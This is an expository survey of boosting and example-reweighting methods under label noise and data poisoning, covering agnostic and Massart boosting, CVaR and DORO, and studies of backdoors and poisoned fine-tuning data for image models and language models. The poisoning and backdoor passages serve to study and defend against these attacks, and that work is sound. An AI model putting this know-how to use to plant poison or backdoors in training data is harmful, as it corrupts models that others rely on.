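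An adversary who corrupts a share c of the examples in one leaf can weaken the measured link between the best split and the label by at most about 3c. Over all leaves, the adversary can therefore weaken it by about 6η on average. The weak-learning assumption guarantees a link of at least γ/2 times the tree's current error, so some leaf still has a useful split until the error falls to roughly 12η/γ. This is 1.2% when γ = 0.1 and η = 0.01%.

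The tolerable noise rate can't be much higher than εγ. In their counterexample, the label depends on a small group of features, each of which is slightly more often + when the label is +. The adversary adds examples in which every feature in the group has the opposite sign to the label, just enough to cancel each correlation. None of these features then looks useful on its own, so the program may split on irrelevant ones until the tree is exponentially large. The adversary needs a noise rate only a logarithmic factor above εγ.

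The tree that tolerates nasty noise can be very large. The theorem allows up to exp(O(1/(γ²ε²))) leaves, and for γ = ε = 0.1 the exponent is of order 10,000. Some targets require a tree of size exponential in 1/γ² even on clean data.

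## Boosting when no rule fits the labels

Most boosting theory assumes that some rule in a known class labels every clean point correctly. Often no such rule exists. Two doctors may label the same scan differently, or the class may be too simple for the real pattern. Agnostic learning, a model from the early 1990s, drops this assumption and allows any distribution over pairs of a point and a label. The best rule in the class has some error err*, which may be large, and the learning algorithm must produce a rule with error at most err* + ε on the same distribution.

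Massart noise is milder. A true rule exists, and an adversary chooses the probability of flipping each point's label, up to a maximum of η. In both settings, noise affects only the labels, not the points.

### What a weak learner can still guarantee

An ordinary weak learner has an error of at most 1/2 − γ under every weighting. No algorithm can guarantee this when the labels are arbitrary. If one doctor labels a scan + and another labels it −, a booster can put half the weight on each copy, and every classifier then has an error of 1/2.

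In 2001, Shai Ben-David, Philip Long and Yishay Mansour introduced agnostic boosting, which requires less of the weak learner. Under every weighting, the weak learner's error may exceed that of the best rule in the class by at most a fixed amount β. If β = 0.2 and err* = 5%, the weak learner's error on equally weighted data is at most 25%.

A booster can improve on 25% only if its weights stay fairly even. If no example weighs more than c times its equal share, the best rule's weighted error is at most c · err*. The table shows how much of the weak learner's advantage remains.

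| Cap, as a multiple of the equal share | Best rule's weighted error, at most | Weak learner's error, at most | Guaranteed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10% | 30% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 0.10 |
| 6 | 30% | 50% | 0 |

Gavinsky, in *Optimally-Smooth Adaptive Boosting and Application to Agnostic Learning* (2003), designed a smooth booster called AdaFlat for this situation. It modifies Impagliazzo's construction by setting each classifier's vote weight to twice its advantage times the average raw weight, so it does not need to know γ in advance. This matters here because the guaranteed advantage shrinks during training, and an analysis based on its smallest value would give a noticeably weaker result.

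As in MadaBoost, the cap holds while the vote still makes enough mistakes. As long as it misclassifies more than a sixth of the sample, no example exceeds six times its equal share. The weak learner keeps an advantage until then, so AdaFlat can bring the error down to about

err*/(1/2 − β),

which is 16.7% in the example. Getting within one percentage point of that takes at most about 28,000 rounds. With β = 0.2, the guarantee improves on a single call to the weak learner only if err* is below 8.6%. It is still far better than the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, which guarantees 16.7% only if err* is below about one in ten billion.

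Gavinsky also argues that under this requirement no booster can guarantee an error below about half of AdaFlat's, or 8.3% here. If the cap is less than half as loose as AdaFlat's, a weak learner could return the same classifier in every round, and that classifier could be wrong on a region the booster cannot predict. The vote's error is therefore not guaranteed to approach the best rule's 5%. The additive allowance β causes this problem because it lets the weak learner guess once the best rule's weighted error reaches 30%.

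Later work uses a multiplicative requirement instead. The correlation of a classifier h is the average of y·h(x), which equals 1 − 2 · error for classifiers that output only labels. A coin flip has an expected correlation of 0 and a perfect rule has 1. An agnostic weak learner returns a classifier with

correlation ≥ r · (best correlation in the class) − ε₀,

where r is a fixed fraction such as 0.1, and ε₀ is a small allowance for limited data. If the labels are pure coin flips, the best correlation is 0 and the weak learner owes nothing. If some rule fits perfectly and ε₀ is negligible, the condition is the ordinary one with γ = r/2. In between, the weak learner has to find something useful even when the best rule's weighted error is 40%.

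### Relabeling instead of reweighting

Kalai and Kanade, in *Potential-Based Agnostic Boosting* (2009), showed that a simple booster can turn this guarantee into an error close to err*. Kalai, Mansour and Verbin had done so a year earlier with a branching program. The newer booster builds up a score H(x), starting from 0, and reduces the same potential as MadaBoost. Each round has four steps:

1. Give each example the weight w = min(1, e^(−yH(x))).
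2. Keep its label with probability w. Otherwise, replace the label with a fair coin flip.
3. Run the weak learner on the relabeled examples to get a classifier g.
4. Compare g with the negated vote, −sign(H). Add whichever has the higher average of w·y·h(x) to H, multiplied by that average.

The final classifier is sign(H) from the round with the fewest errors on a separate sample.

Suppose an example has the label + and a score of 1.2, so its weight is e^(−1.2), or about 0.30. The booster keeps the + with probability 0.30 and chooses the label by a fair coin flip with probability 0.70. The weak learner therefore receives + with probability 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65 and − with probability 0.35. A classifier that predicts + here gains 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 in correlation on average, the same as it would gain if the example had its original label and a weight of 0.30.

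| Margin yH(x) | Weight w | Chance that the weak learner receives the original label |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 80% |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 52% |

Each point appears once in the relabeled sample whatever its weight, so the distribution over points is the same in every round. The weak learner therefore has to handle only the distribution the points come from, although it must handle arbitrary labels.

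Some weak learners work only under one distribution. If the points are uniformly random bit strings, an algorithm that can query the label of any string can find the parity rule (whether an even or odd number of certain bits are on) that correlates best with the labels. For decision trees with t leaves, this algorithm is an agnostic weak learner with r = 1/t, and boosting it gives an agnostic learner for such trees. The same method works in theory for linear rules on uniform bits, but it is impractical because the weak learner searches products of up to 20/ε₀⁴ features, which is 200,000 for ε₀ = 0.1.

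### Why every round makes progress

Suppose the best rule has an error of 10% and the current vote has an error of 20%, so their correlations with the labels are 0.8 and 0.6. The booster relabels only examples that the vote gets right. Replacing part of such a label with coin flips removes the same part of the example's contribution to the vote's correlation, and it lowers any other rule's correlation by at most as much. The best rule's correlation on the relabeled data is therefore still at least 0.2 higher than the vote's.

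If the best rule's correlation on the relabeled data is at least 0.1, the weak learner must return a classifier with correlation at least 0.1r − ε₀. If the best rule's correlation is below 0.1, the vote's correlation must be below −0.1, so the negated vote has a correlation above 0.1. Adding the negated vote moves every score toward zero by the same amount, which corrects scores that have become too large in magnitude.

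Adding q times a classifier with correlation q lowers the average potential by at least q²/2. The potential starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the booster can't keep making such progress forever. After 29/(r²ε²) rounds, a count that allows for estimation errors, some vote has a correlation within ε₀/r + ε of the best. For r = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, which is one percentage point of excess error if ε₀ is ignored, this is about 7.3 million rounds. The weak learner's allowance, ε₀, is also multiplied by 1/r, so with r = 0.1 an ε₀ of 0.001 can add as much as half a percentage point to the final error.

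This guarantee also covers random label flips, even though the potential is convex and Long and Servedio proved that such flips defeat every convex potential booster. According to Kalai and Kanade, the two results are consistent because the theorem does not cover boosters that use the negated vote, and because an agnostic weak learner has to meet a stronger condition than a weak learner for random flips.

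The four-example data set shows both. With g = 0.0041 and 10% of the labels flipped, the vote that minimizes MadaBoost's potential misclassifies both penalizers, and neither feature has any correlation with the data as relabeled at that vote. But a rule that always predicts + has a correlation of about 0.49, so a weak learner that can return only these two features does not meet the agnostic condition. The negated vote has a correlation of about 0.33. Adding it raises the penalizers' scores from −0.14 to 0.19, and the resulting vote classifies all four examples correctly.

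On ordinary data the difference is small. Kalai and Kanade boosted decision stumps on eight data sets. With no added noise, the average error was 14.7% for AdaBoost, 15.1% for MadaBoost and 15.2% for their booster. With 20% of the labels flipped, the averages were 31.2%, 30.4% and 30.5%. The test labels were apparently noisy too, in which case even a perfect rule would have shown an error of about 20%. Their booster gave the weak learner both versions of each example, weighted by their probabilities (0.65 and 0.35 in the example above), because drawing labels at random worked much worse.

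### How many examples agnostic boosting needs

Kalai and Kanade's booster needs on the order of 1/(r²ε²) rounds and the same number of fresh examples in each round, so on the order of 1/(r⁴ε⁴) examples in total. A 2020 booster by Nataly Brukhim and colleagues uses the same sample in every round. This works on the training data, but the vote becomes more complex with each round, so the bound for fresh data is worse.

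Ghai and Singh's *Sample-Efficient Agnostic Boosting* (2024) reuses only part of the data. The vote changes little from one round to the next, so most of the relabeled examples from earlier rounds are still nearly right. Their booster mixes these with about 1/(rε) new examples per round, which lowers the total number of examples to order 1/(r³ε³). They also found a gap in the 2009 proof, which compares g with the negated vote on the same examples in every round even though the vote already depends on them. Drawing new examples for each comparison closes the gap without changing the order of the bound.

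The best possible order is 1/(r²ε²). *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2025) reaches it with an algorithm that relabels a third of the sample in every possible way and boosts each relabeling, about 10¹⁰⁰ of them for 1,000 examples. The published version adds a nearly matching lower bound.

da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026), in *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*, avoid the relabeling. Their algorithm runs the weak learner on every possible sequence of m₀ examples from half the data, where m₀ is the number the weak learner needs. Some of these sequences contain only examples that the best rule gets right. On those examples a perfect rule exists, so the weak learner behaves like an ordinary one, and AdaBoost could build an accurate vote from its classifiers. The algorithm does not know which sequences these are, so it tries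 every vote of a certain size and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the other half of the data.

The table compares the bounds for r = ε = 0.1. It leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the base classifiers.

| Booster | Order of labeled examples | r = ε = 0.1 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brukhim and colleagues | 1/(r⁴ε⁶) | 10,000,000,000 | polynomial |
| Kalai and Kanade | 1/(r⁴ε⁴) | 100,000,000 | polynomial |
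| Ghai and Singh, 2024 | 1/(r³ε³) | 1,000,000 | polynomial |
| da Cunha and colleagues, 2025 | 1/(r²ε²) | 10,000 | exponential in the sample size |
| da Cunha and colleagues, 2026 | 1/(r²ε²) | 10,000 | polynomial in the sample size if all else is fixed |

The 2026 algorithm is still far from practical. If the weak learner needs 20 examples and the sample has 1,000, the first step alone covers 500²⁰ sequences, or about 10⁵⁴. It is an open question whether an algorithm can reach the best order in time polynomial in every parameter.

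The last two algorithms require only that r be larger than ε₀, whereas the efficient boosters need ε₀ to shrink with the target ε. The last two reach the order in the table if r − ε₀ is a fixed fraction of r. They also need only about 1/(r²ε) examples when err* is no larger than about ε, as in ordinary boosting.

*Sample-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Unlabeled Data* (Ghai and Singh, 2025) offers a polynomial-time alternative that uses order 1/(r²ε²) labeled examples along with unlabeled points. According to da Cunha and colleagues, it needs order 1/(r³ε³) unlabeled points. This is a good trade when labels cost much more than unlabeled points.

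There is little evidence on how these boosters perform in practice. Ghai and Singh (2024) compared their booster with the two older efficient ones on six data sets, each at four levels of label noise. Theirs was the most accurate in 18 of the 24 comparisons. But the measured differences are imprecise, since on one small data set its accuracy rose from 88% to 94% when they added 5% noise. They also did not include AdaBoost or any smooth booster.

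### Massart noise

An agnostic booster would handle Massart noise if it had an agnostic weak learner, but some classes probably have no efficient agnostic weak learner. For linear rules, even weak agnostic learning is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore start from a weak learner that has to handle only Massart noise, but must do so under every distribution of points.

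A smooth booster can break that weak learner's guarantee. Suppose the adversary flips a point's label with probability 10%, and the vote already gives the point a score of 3 in the right direction. With MadaBoost's weights, each correctly labeled copy has a raw weight of 0.05 and each mislabeled copy has a raw weight of 1. The correct copies then contribute 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the mislabeled ones contribute 0.1. As a result, 69% of the weight at this point has the wrong label, but Massart noise requires that share to be below 50%. A cap on each example's weight doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't limit the ratio between two examples' weights.

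This is why their booster withholds examples with strong scores. But a strong score can be wrong, so in each round the booster also measures the vote's error on the withheld examples. If that error is clearly above η, the vote can still improve on them, so the booster includes them again, with upper and lower limits on their weights to keep the wrong labels in the minority.

If the weak learner tolerates any ceiling below 1/2 − α, the final error against the noisy labels is at most η(1 + O(α)), after on the order of log²(1/η)/γ² rounds. This bound can be much higher than the best possible error. For example, if the adversary flips labels with probability 20% on 5% of the points and leaves the rest alone, the true rule has an error of 1%, but the booster guarantees only an error of at most about 20%.

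Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that efficient black-box boosters cannot avoid this gap in general. Their lower bound goes further than Kalai and Servedio's barrier for random label flips, where the best possible error is η itself.

Under Massart noise, the booster still gives the first efficient algorithm for learning unions of a fixed number of axis-aligned boxes. It boosts a simple weak learner that can find a box lying entirely within the negative region. Agnostic boosting probably can't achieve this, because weak agnostic learning is hard even for a single box.

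### If the adversary can also move the points

An agnostic guarantee that holds for every distribution also covers planted points. Suppose a rule in the class labels all clean points correctly, and an adversary replaces a fraction η of the examples with draws from a distribution of its own. The corrupted data is just another distribution over points and labels, on which the true rule has an error of at most η. The booster's error on it is then at most η + ε. Clean examples make up a fraction 1 − η of this data, so the error on clean points is at most

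(η + ε)/(1 − η).

For η = 5% and ε = 1%, the bound is 6.3%. As ε shrinks, the bound approaches η/(1 − η), the Kearns–Li limit for fixed rules. SmoothBoost tolerates far less noise for the same accuracy, but it requires much less of its weak learner. That learner has to tolerate only a small share of corrupted data, whereas an agnostic weak learner that works for every distribution has to handle any labels on any points. Handling an adversary that adapts to the sample requires a further argument, because the examples are no longer independent.

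The main attraction of relabeling is that the weak learner needs to work under only one distribution, but the guarantee does not carry over to such a learner. Planted points change the distribution, and relabeling passes them on to the weak learner in every round. Relabeling also does not reduce the influence of wrong labels compared with reweighting. Suppose 1% of the examples are corrupted and the vote gets them all wrong, so they keep their labels, while the clean examples have an average weight of 0.1. The corrupted examples then hold 9% of the total weight, and the other labels that the weak learner receives are mostly coin flips. Ghai and Singh (2025) prove a guarantee that tolerates some mismatch between the labeled and unlabeled points, but it does not cover planted labeled examples.

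Massart boosting loses its guarantee as soon as the adversary can add points. If a clean point makes up 0.5% of the sample and the adversary adds copies with the opposite label that make up another 1%, two thirds of the labels at that point are wrong, while the Massart model requires fewer than half to be wrong on average. AdaFlat handles added points better because its weight cap limits the corrupted share of the total weight wherever the adversary puts them.

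## Training methods that reweight examples, on poisoned data

Ordinary training of a neural network minimizes the average loss over the examples, weighting them equally. A network can reach a low average loss and still fail on a small group, such as speakers with an uncommon accent. Many training methods therefore give more weight to examples with high losses, as boosters do, although they usually train a single network rather than combining several by vote. If someone has poisoned the data by planting or altering examples, these methods can put too much weight on the poisoned examples, as AdaBoost can. In one of the most common methods, the weight on the poisoned examples has exactly the same limit as in smooth boosting.

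### The worst fraction of the examples

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. Suppose ten examples have losses of 4.0, 3.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their average is 1.0, and their CVaR at α = 20% is 3.5, the average of the top two.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, write the same quantity as a maximum over weightings:

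CVaR = max Σ w(j)ℓ(j), where the weights add up to 1 and no w(j) exceeds 1/(αm).

The allowed weightings are the smooth distributions with κ = α. The weighted loss is largest when the example with the highest loss gets the maximum weight, then the next highest, until no weight is left. If αm is a whole number, the αm examples with the highest losses share the weight equally, so the largest weighted loss is their average loss.

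In practice, a program can use a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, which Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, also take as their starting point:

CVaR = min over t of [t + (1/(αm)) Σ max(ℓ(j) − t, 0)].

The best t is the cutoff between the worst fraction of losses and the rest. For the ten losses, t = 3.0 gives 3.0 + (4.0 − 3.0)/2 = 3.5. Only examples above the cutoff affect the next training step, each with weight 1/(αm).

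LPBoost, an older boosting algorithm, finds the smooth distribution on which even the best classifier so far does badly, and trains the next classifier on it. Zhai and colleagues prove that finding this distribution is equivalent to finding the voting weights with the lowest CVaR, where an example's loss is the share of the vote that gets it wrong. If a weak learner has advantage γ on every smooth distribution, some weighted vote of its classifiers has a CVaR of at most 1/2 − γ. That vote's majority is then wrong on fewer than αm examples, because αm examples with a loss of at least 1/2 would make the CVaR at least 1/2. SmoothBoost gives the same guarantee with κ in place of α.

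For a single deterministic classifier, minimizing CVaR has no advantage over minimizing error if the loss only counts mistakes. CVaR then equals the smaller of 1 and the error divided by α, so the classifier with the lowest error also has the lowest CVaR. CVaR training changes the result for a single network only because networks train on graded losses, such as the log loss, which keeps growing as a wrong prediction is made with more confidence.

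Since α plays the same role as κ, poisoned examples that make up a fraction η of the data can hold up to η/α of the weight. If 1% of the data is poisoned, those examples can hold up to 10% of the weight at α = 10% and all of the weight at α = 1%. CVaR training reaches this limit as soon as the poisoned examples have the highest losses, whereas SmoothBoost approaches it over many rounds.

### Outliers and the DORO remedy

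CVaR belongs to a family of methods called distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimize the loss on the worst distribution within some distance of the training data. Another member, χ²-DRO, limits the mean squared change in the weights and sets no fixed cap on any one of them. At the usual setting for protecting a group that makes up a fraction α of the data, a poisoned fraction η can hold up to

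η + (1/α − 1)√(η(1 − η)),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For η = 1% and α = 10%, this is 91%, compared with 10% for CVaR.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) traced much of DRO's poor performance to outliers. They trained a small network on COMPAS, a data set about whether defendants reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. Both DRO methods were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated while the loss fell steadily. The researchers then ran five rounds of training an ordinary model and deleting the 200 examples with the highest losses. On the remaining 4,049 examples, DRO was accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the labels in this cleaned set barely affected ordinary training but made both DRO methods inaccurate and unstable again. The label flipping is stronger evidence than the deletions, since some of the deleted examples may have been correct but difficult.

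Their remedy, DORO, drops the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. They tested it on COMPAS, on CelebA (photographs of faces, labeled by hair color) and on CivilComments (online comments, labeled by toxicity). The table shows accuracy on the worst-off group.

| Data set | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | χ²-DRO | χ²-DRO with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
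| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO helped in all six comparisons, although the gain for χ²-DRO on CelebA is well within the margin of error. The results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used group labels on validation data to choose the settings and the best model from each run. The outliers were errors already in the data, so these tests provide little evidence of how DORO would perform against an adversary.

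The smallest CelebA group made up about 0.8% of the data, but DORO worked best with α at about 25%. The weight bound may be one reason. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of the data is noise. If DORO failed to remove that noise, the noise could receive up to 62% of the weight at α = 0.8%, but only 2% at α = 25%.

An adversary can also keep the poisoned examples' losses just below DORO's cutoff. DORO then drops clean examples instead, and the limit on the poisoned share rises slightly, to η/(α(1 − ε)). Even so, a theorem in the DORO paper shows that if the loss has a bounded second moment on clean data, the model that minimizes DORO's objective has a clean CVaR within order √ε of the best possible. But training may not find that model, and Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that the practical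 algorithm has no error bound. They call CVaR the opposite of robust estimation because it puts all its weight on the largest losses. Their own algorithm has a guarantee of order √ε, even if the adversary sees the data first, but only for linear models with convex losses of limited slope. It replaces ordinary averages of the data points with averages that a few extreme points cannot move far.

### Small groups and a first model's mistakes

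If the training data has group labels, group DRO can minimize the loss of the worst-off group. It can put all its weight on one group, so each example in a group that makes up 1% of the data can get up to 100 times the weight it would have under uniform weighting. An adversary gains the most by hiding poisoned examples in the smallest group.

Other methods have to infer the groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains one model, raises the weight of the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model on the reweighted data. This is close to a single round of boosting, except that it discards the first model instead of combining its predictions with the second model's. GEORGE (2020) looks for small clusters in a first model's internal representations and gives the examples in them more weight.

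Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested both methods on poisoned versions of two data sets, Waterbirds (4,795 training images of birds) and CelebA (162,770 of faces). Most of their attacks were backdoors, which add a small trigger pattern and a wrong label to some training images so that the model later gives that label to any image with the trigger. In a clean-label attack, the adversary slightly alters images but keeps their correct labels. They poisoned 1% of the data, or 2% for an attack that tries to lower accuracy on one group. For comparison, they also ran each method with the poisoned images removed from the set that gets extra weight.

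| Method, data set and attack | Poisoned images flagged | Smallest group flagged | Attack success | Success without extra weight on poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, CelebA, backdoor | 99.9% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 0.3% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 94.6% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, attack on a group | 98.2% | 94.6% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, clean-label | 100% | 96.2% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
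| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 93.4% | 15.8% | 0.4% |

Both methods found the small group they were meant to help, but they flagged the poisoned images even more reliably. The clean-label result is weak evidence of amplification, because that attack had only five target images. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy was about 79% with or without the extra weight on the poisoned images, so this usual measure of success for these methods did not reveal the backdoor.

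The CelebA attack succeeded with the poisoned images holding only a modest share of the weight. Just Train Twice flagged about 11% of the training set, so the poisoned images, which made up 1% of the set, would have held only about 9% of the weight even if the flagged images had held all of it. In the comparison run, the poisoned images held less than 1% of the weight because only other images gained weight.

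The paper also proves a limit on using loss to find small groups. Suppose the first model gives correct labels an average probability of 95% in the group where that average is highest. If an adversary flips labels in that group, the model gives the flipped labels an average probability of only 5%. This is lower than the average for correct labels in any real group, as long as there are too few flips to change the model much. If the probabilities also vary little within each group, a rule that selects high-loss examples nearly always ranks the poisoned examples above those in the small group it is meant to find.

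Hard-example mining trains only on the highest-loss examples in each batch, the small random set of examples used for one training step. This is CVaR computed on each batch separately, so the bound η/α holds only on average. If 1% of the data is poisoned and training keeps the top ten examples from each batch of 100, about 8% of batches contain at least three poisoned examples, which can then receive 30% or more of the weight in that step. DORO also works in batches, and at ε = 1% it drops one example from each batch of 100, but 26% of batches contain two or more poisoned examples.

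### Giving high losses less weight

The opposite approach treats a high loss as a sign of corruption. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) alternates between selecting a fixed fraction of the examples, those with the smallest losses under the current model, and updating the model on them. If the method keeps 80% of the data, each kept example weighs 1/(0.8m), so the distribution is also smooth, with κ = 0.8. Trimming picks the smooth distribution with the lowest loss, whereas CVaR picks the one with the highest. The table applies each method to the ten losses above. Suppose the example with a loss of 4.0 has a wrong label, while the one with a loss of 3.0 is correct but rare.

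| Method | Weight on 4.0 (wrong label) | Weight on 3.0 (rare, correct) | Weight on 1.0 | Weight on the other seven | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 1.0 |
| CVaR, α = 20% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| DORO, ε = 10%, α = 20% | 0 | 56% | 44% | 0 | 2.1 |
| Trimming, 80% kept | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0.4 |

Trimming keeps the poisoned share of the weight low whatever the adversary does. If 1% of the data is poisoned and the method keeps 90%, the poisoned examples can hold at most about 1.1% of the weight. But trimming can also remove rare examples, and in the table it drops the rare example along with the mislabeled one. DORO handles this case correctly only because ε happens to match the number of wrong labels.

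Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured this drawback for EPIc, a defense that removes examples whose gradients are unlike those of other examples. EPIc removed nearly all the poisoned images, but also most of the smallest group. On a tenth of CelebA, it cut the backdoor's success rate to 0.1%, but accuracy on the worst group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers stopped it from removing small-group images. Overall accuracy was 94% in both cases. When they combined a defense with a group method, settings that removed enough poison also removed the small group, and gentler settings left poison that the group method amplified.

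*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) learns the weights from a small set of trusted examples rather than from the training loss. At each step, the method uses gradients to check whether slightly more weight on an example would lower the loss on the trusted set, and gives the example zero weight if it would not. A rare but correct example can therefore keep its weight even when its loss is high, if the trusted set contains similar examples.

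The protection can wear off during training. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes three stages. First the weights of mislabeled examples fall, then they stay at zero while the model fits the clean data, and finally the weights become unstable and stop filtering out the wrong labels. One likely reason is that once the model fits the trusted set, that set's gradient is close to zero and provides little information about which examples help. A trusted set also protects poorly against backdoors. It contains no images with the trigger, so the model may learn the trigger without changing its loss on the trusted set.

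### Poison that is easy to learn

High-loss weighting and trimming both rely on assumptions about the losses of poisoned examples. Easy points with flipped labels usually have high losses at first, but backdoor examples can be the easiest in the data set to fit, because one trigger pattern predicts their label every time.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with nine attacks. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the nine attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. At that point CVaR would give most of the poisoned images no weight, but the model has already learned the backdoor. Trimming would keep the poisoned images and drop difficult clean ones.

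Dropping the examples with the lowest losses does not solve the problem, because some poisoned images have high losses and a few of the attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. After about 20 passes, many clean images have low losses too. The paper's defense first holds losses near a fixed level, so that only the fastest-learned examples fall below it. It then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest losses and trains the model to get them wrong.

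These results seem to contradict *Like Oil and Water*, where the first model got nearly all the poisoned images wrong. The two experiments used different amounts of poison and different training. A trigger in 10% of the images is a strong pattern, while one in 1% may be too rare for a heavily regularized first model to learn. The clean-label images in that study also came from the smallest group, which was already difficult. The loss of a poisoned example therefore depends on the attack, which an adversary controls, as well as on the model and the stage of training.

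### Evidence from language models

Some recent methods for language models raise the weight of difficult text. *DataFlex* (2026), a software framework for choosing and weighting training data, lists a method by Sow and colleagues that gives larger weights to samples with higher losses and reports better results. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) first raises the weight of samples with high self-influence, meaning those that strongly affect the model's loss on themselves. Later in training it lowers their weight, because by then they are more likely to be noise.

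Tests of such weightings on corrupted data are scarce, and the most detailed one comes from reinforcement learning. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained the language model Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 math problems, half of which had wrong answers in the answer key. The model wrote several solutions to each problem and was rewarded for those whose answers matched the key. In the harder version, each wrong answer in the key was one the model itself had produced, so training could reward it. The table shows the average score on six math benchmarks.

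| Training method | Wrong answers the model produces | Wrong answers it never produces |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| All problems | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Only small-loss problems | 18.1 | 36.6 |
| A random selection of problems | 34.8 | 38.0 |
| Replacing suspicious answers | 41.9 | 44.9 |

Keeping the small-loss problems was much worse than picking problems at random, and in the harder test it left the model worse than before training. In this kind of training, a small loss often means that the model's solutions to a problem were all right or all wrong, so comparing them taught it nothing. The best method changed labels instead of weights, replacing an answer in the key when the model's most common answer stayed the same over time and became more frequent. The table covers one small model, and no adversary with a goal produced the errors, but the results show that keeping small-loss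 examples, a rule for ordinary classifiers, can fail badly in a different kind of training.

Results for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, are more encouraging where trusted data is available. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) corrupted the worked solutions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Weighting examples by how much they were expected to help on a holdout set gave results comparable to, though not as good as, training on the original solutions. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) trained smaller models to find names in text that language models had labeled. Reweighting worked best when it matched the kinds of errors the labeling model made, and measuring those errors also requires a small set of clean labels.

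*High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) studied a setting closer to an actual attack, testing whether selecting fine-tuning data by quality scores removes harmful examples that someone has planted. Selection reduced the amount of poison, but inconsistently, and it could also discard useful data. Some samples with high quality scores affected the model's parameters in much the same way as openly harmful ones, so a quality score, like a loss, does not measure what a model learns from an example.

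Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into clean pretraining text and trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, with 20 runs per setting (*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*). Noise made some runs diverge, meaning that the loss rose sharply and stayed high. Noise drawn from only five tokens was the most harmful, and deeper models were more prone to diverge. A 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs with 5% noise, while no run on clean data diverged. The study did not test reweighting. None of these experiments measures what a cap on example weights does when an adversary plants text in a language model's training data.

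### What carries over from smooth boosting

The weight bound applies to any training method that caps example weights, including neural network training, because its proof relies only on counting examples. The accuracy guarantee does not apply as broadly, for three reasons.

SmoothBoost's guarantee requires a weak learner with proven noise tolerance, and no such proof exists for a neural network trained by gradient descent. CVaR training also doesn't combine many classifiers by vote, as SmoothBoost does.

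Second, capping an example's weight does not cap its gradient. Servedio's proof for linear rules also had to limit the length of every point, and the size of an example's gradient plays the same role here. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) describes the effect in fine-tuning, where the correction toward a token in an example answer gets stronger as the model's probability for that token falls. With the usual log loss, the pull on the token's score is 1 − p, where p is that probability. If 990 clean tokens have p = 0.99 and 10 poisoned ones have p = 0.01, all with equal weight, the total pull is 990 × 0.01 = 9.9 from the clean tokens and 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 from the poisoned ones, so the poisoned tokens supply half the pull with 1% of the weight.

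Limiting the gradient of the whole batch, as Zhang and colleagues did in their pretraining runs, shortens the step but leaves these proportions unchanged. Limiting each example's gradient separately would bound the poisoned examples' effect on a single step, but that alone does not bound the final model's error. Mulumudi and colleagues prove error bounds for a version of CVaR that limits both weight and size. It cuts off extreme losses, splits the data into blocks and takes the median of the blocks' averages, so an adversary would have to corrupt about half the blocks to control the result. Their guarantee applies to the model that minimizes this objective, which gradient descent on a neural network may not find. They also show that even without an adversary, a single observation can change which model has the lowest ordinary CVaR when extreme losses are common enough. Their error bounds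 grow in proportion to 1/α, so for losses with finite variance, reducing α from 10% to 1% requires about 100 times as much data for the same bound.

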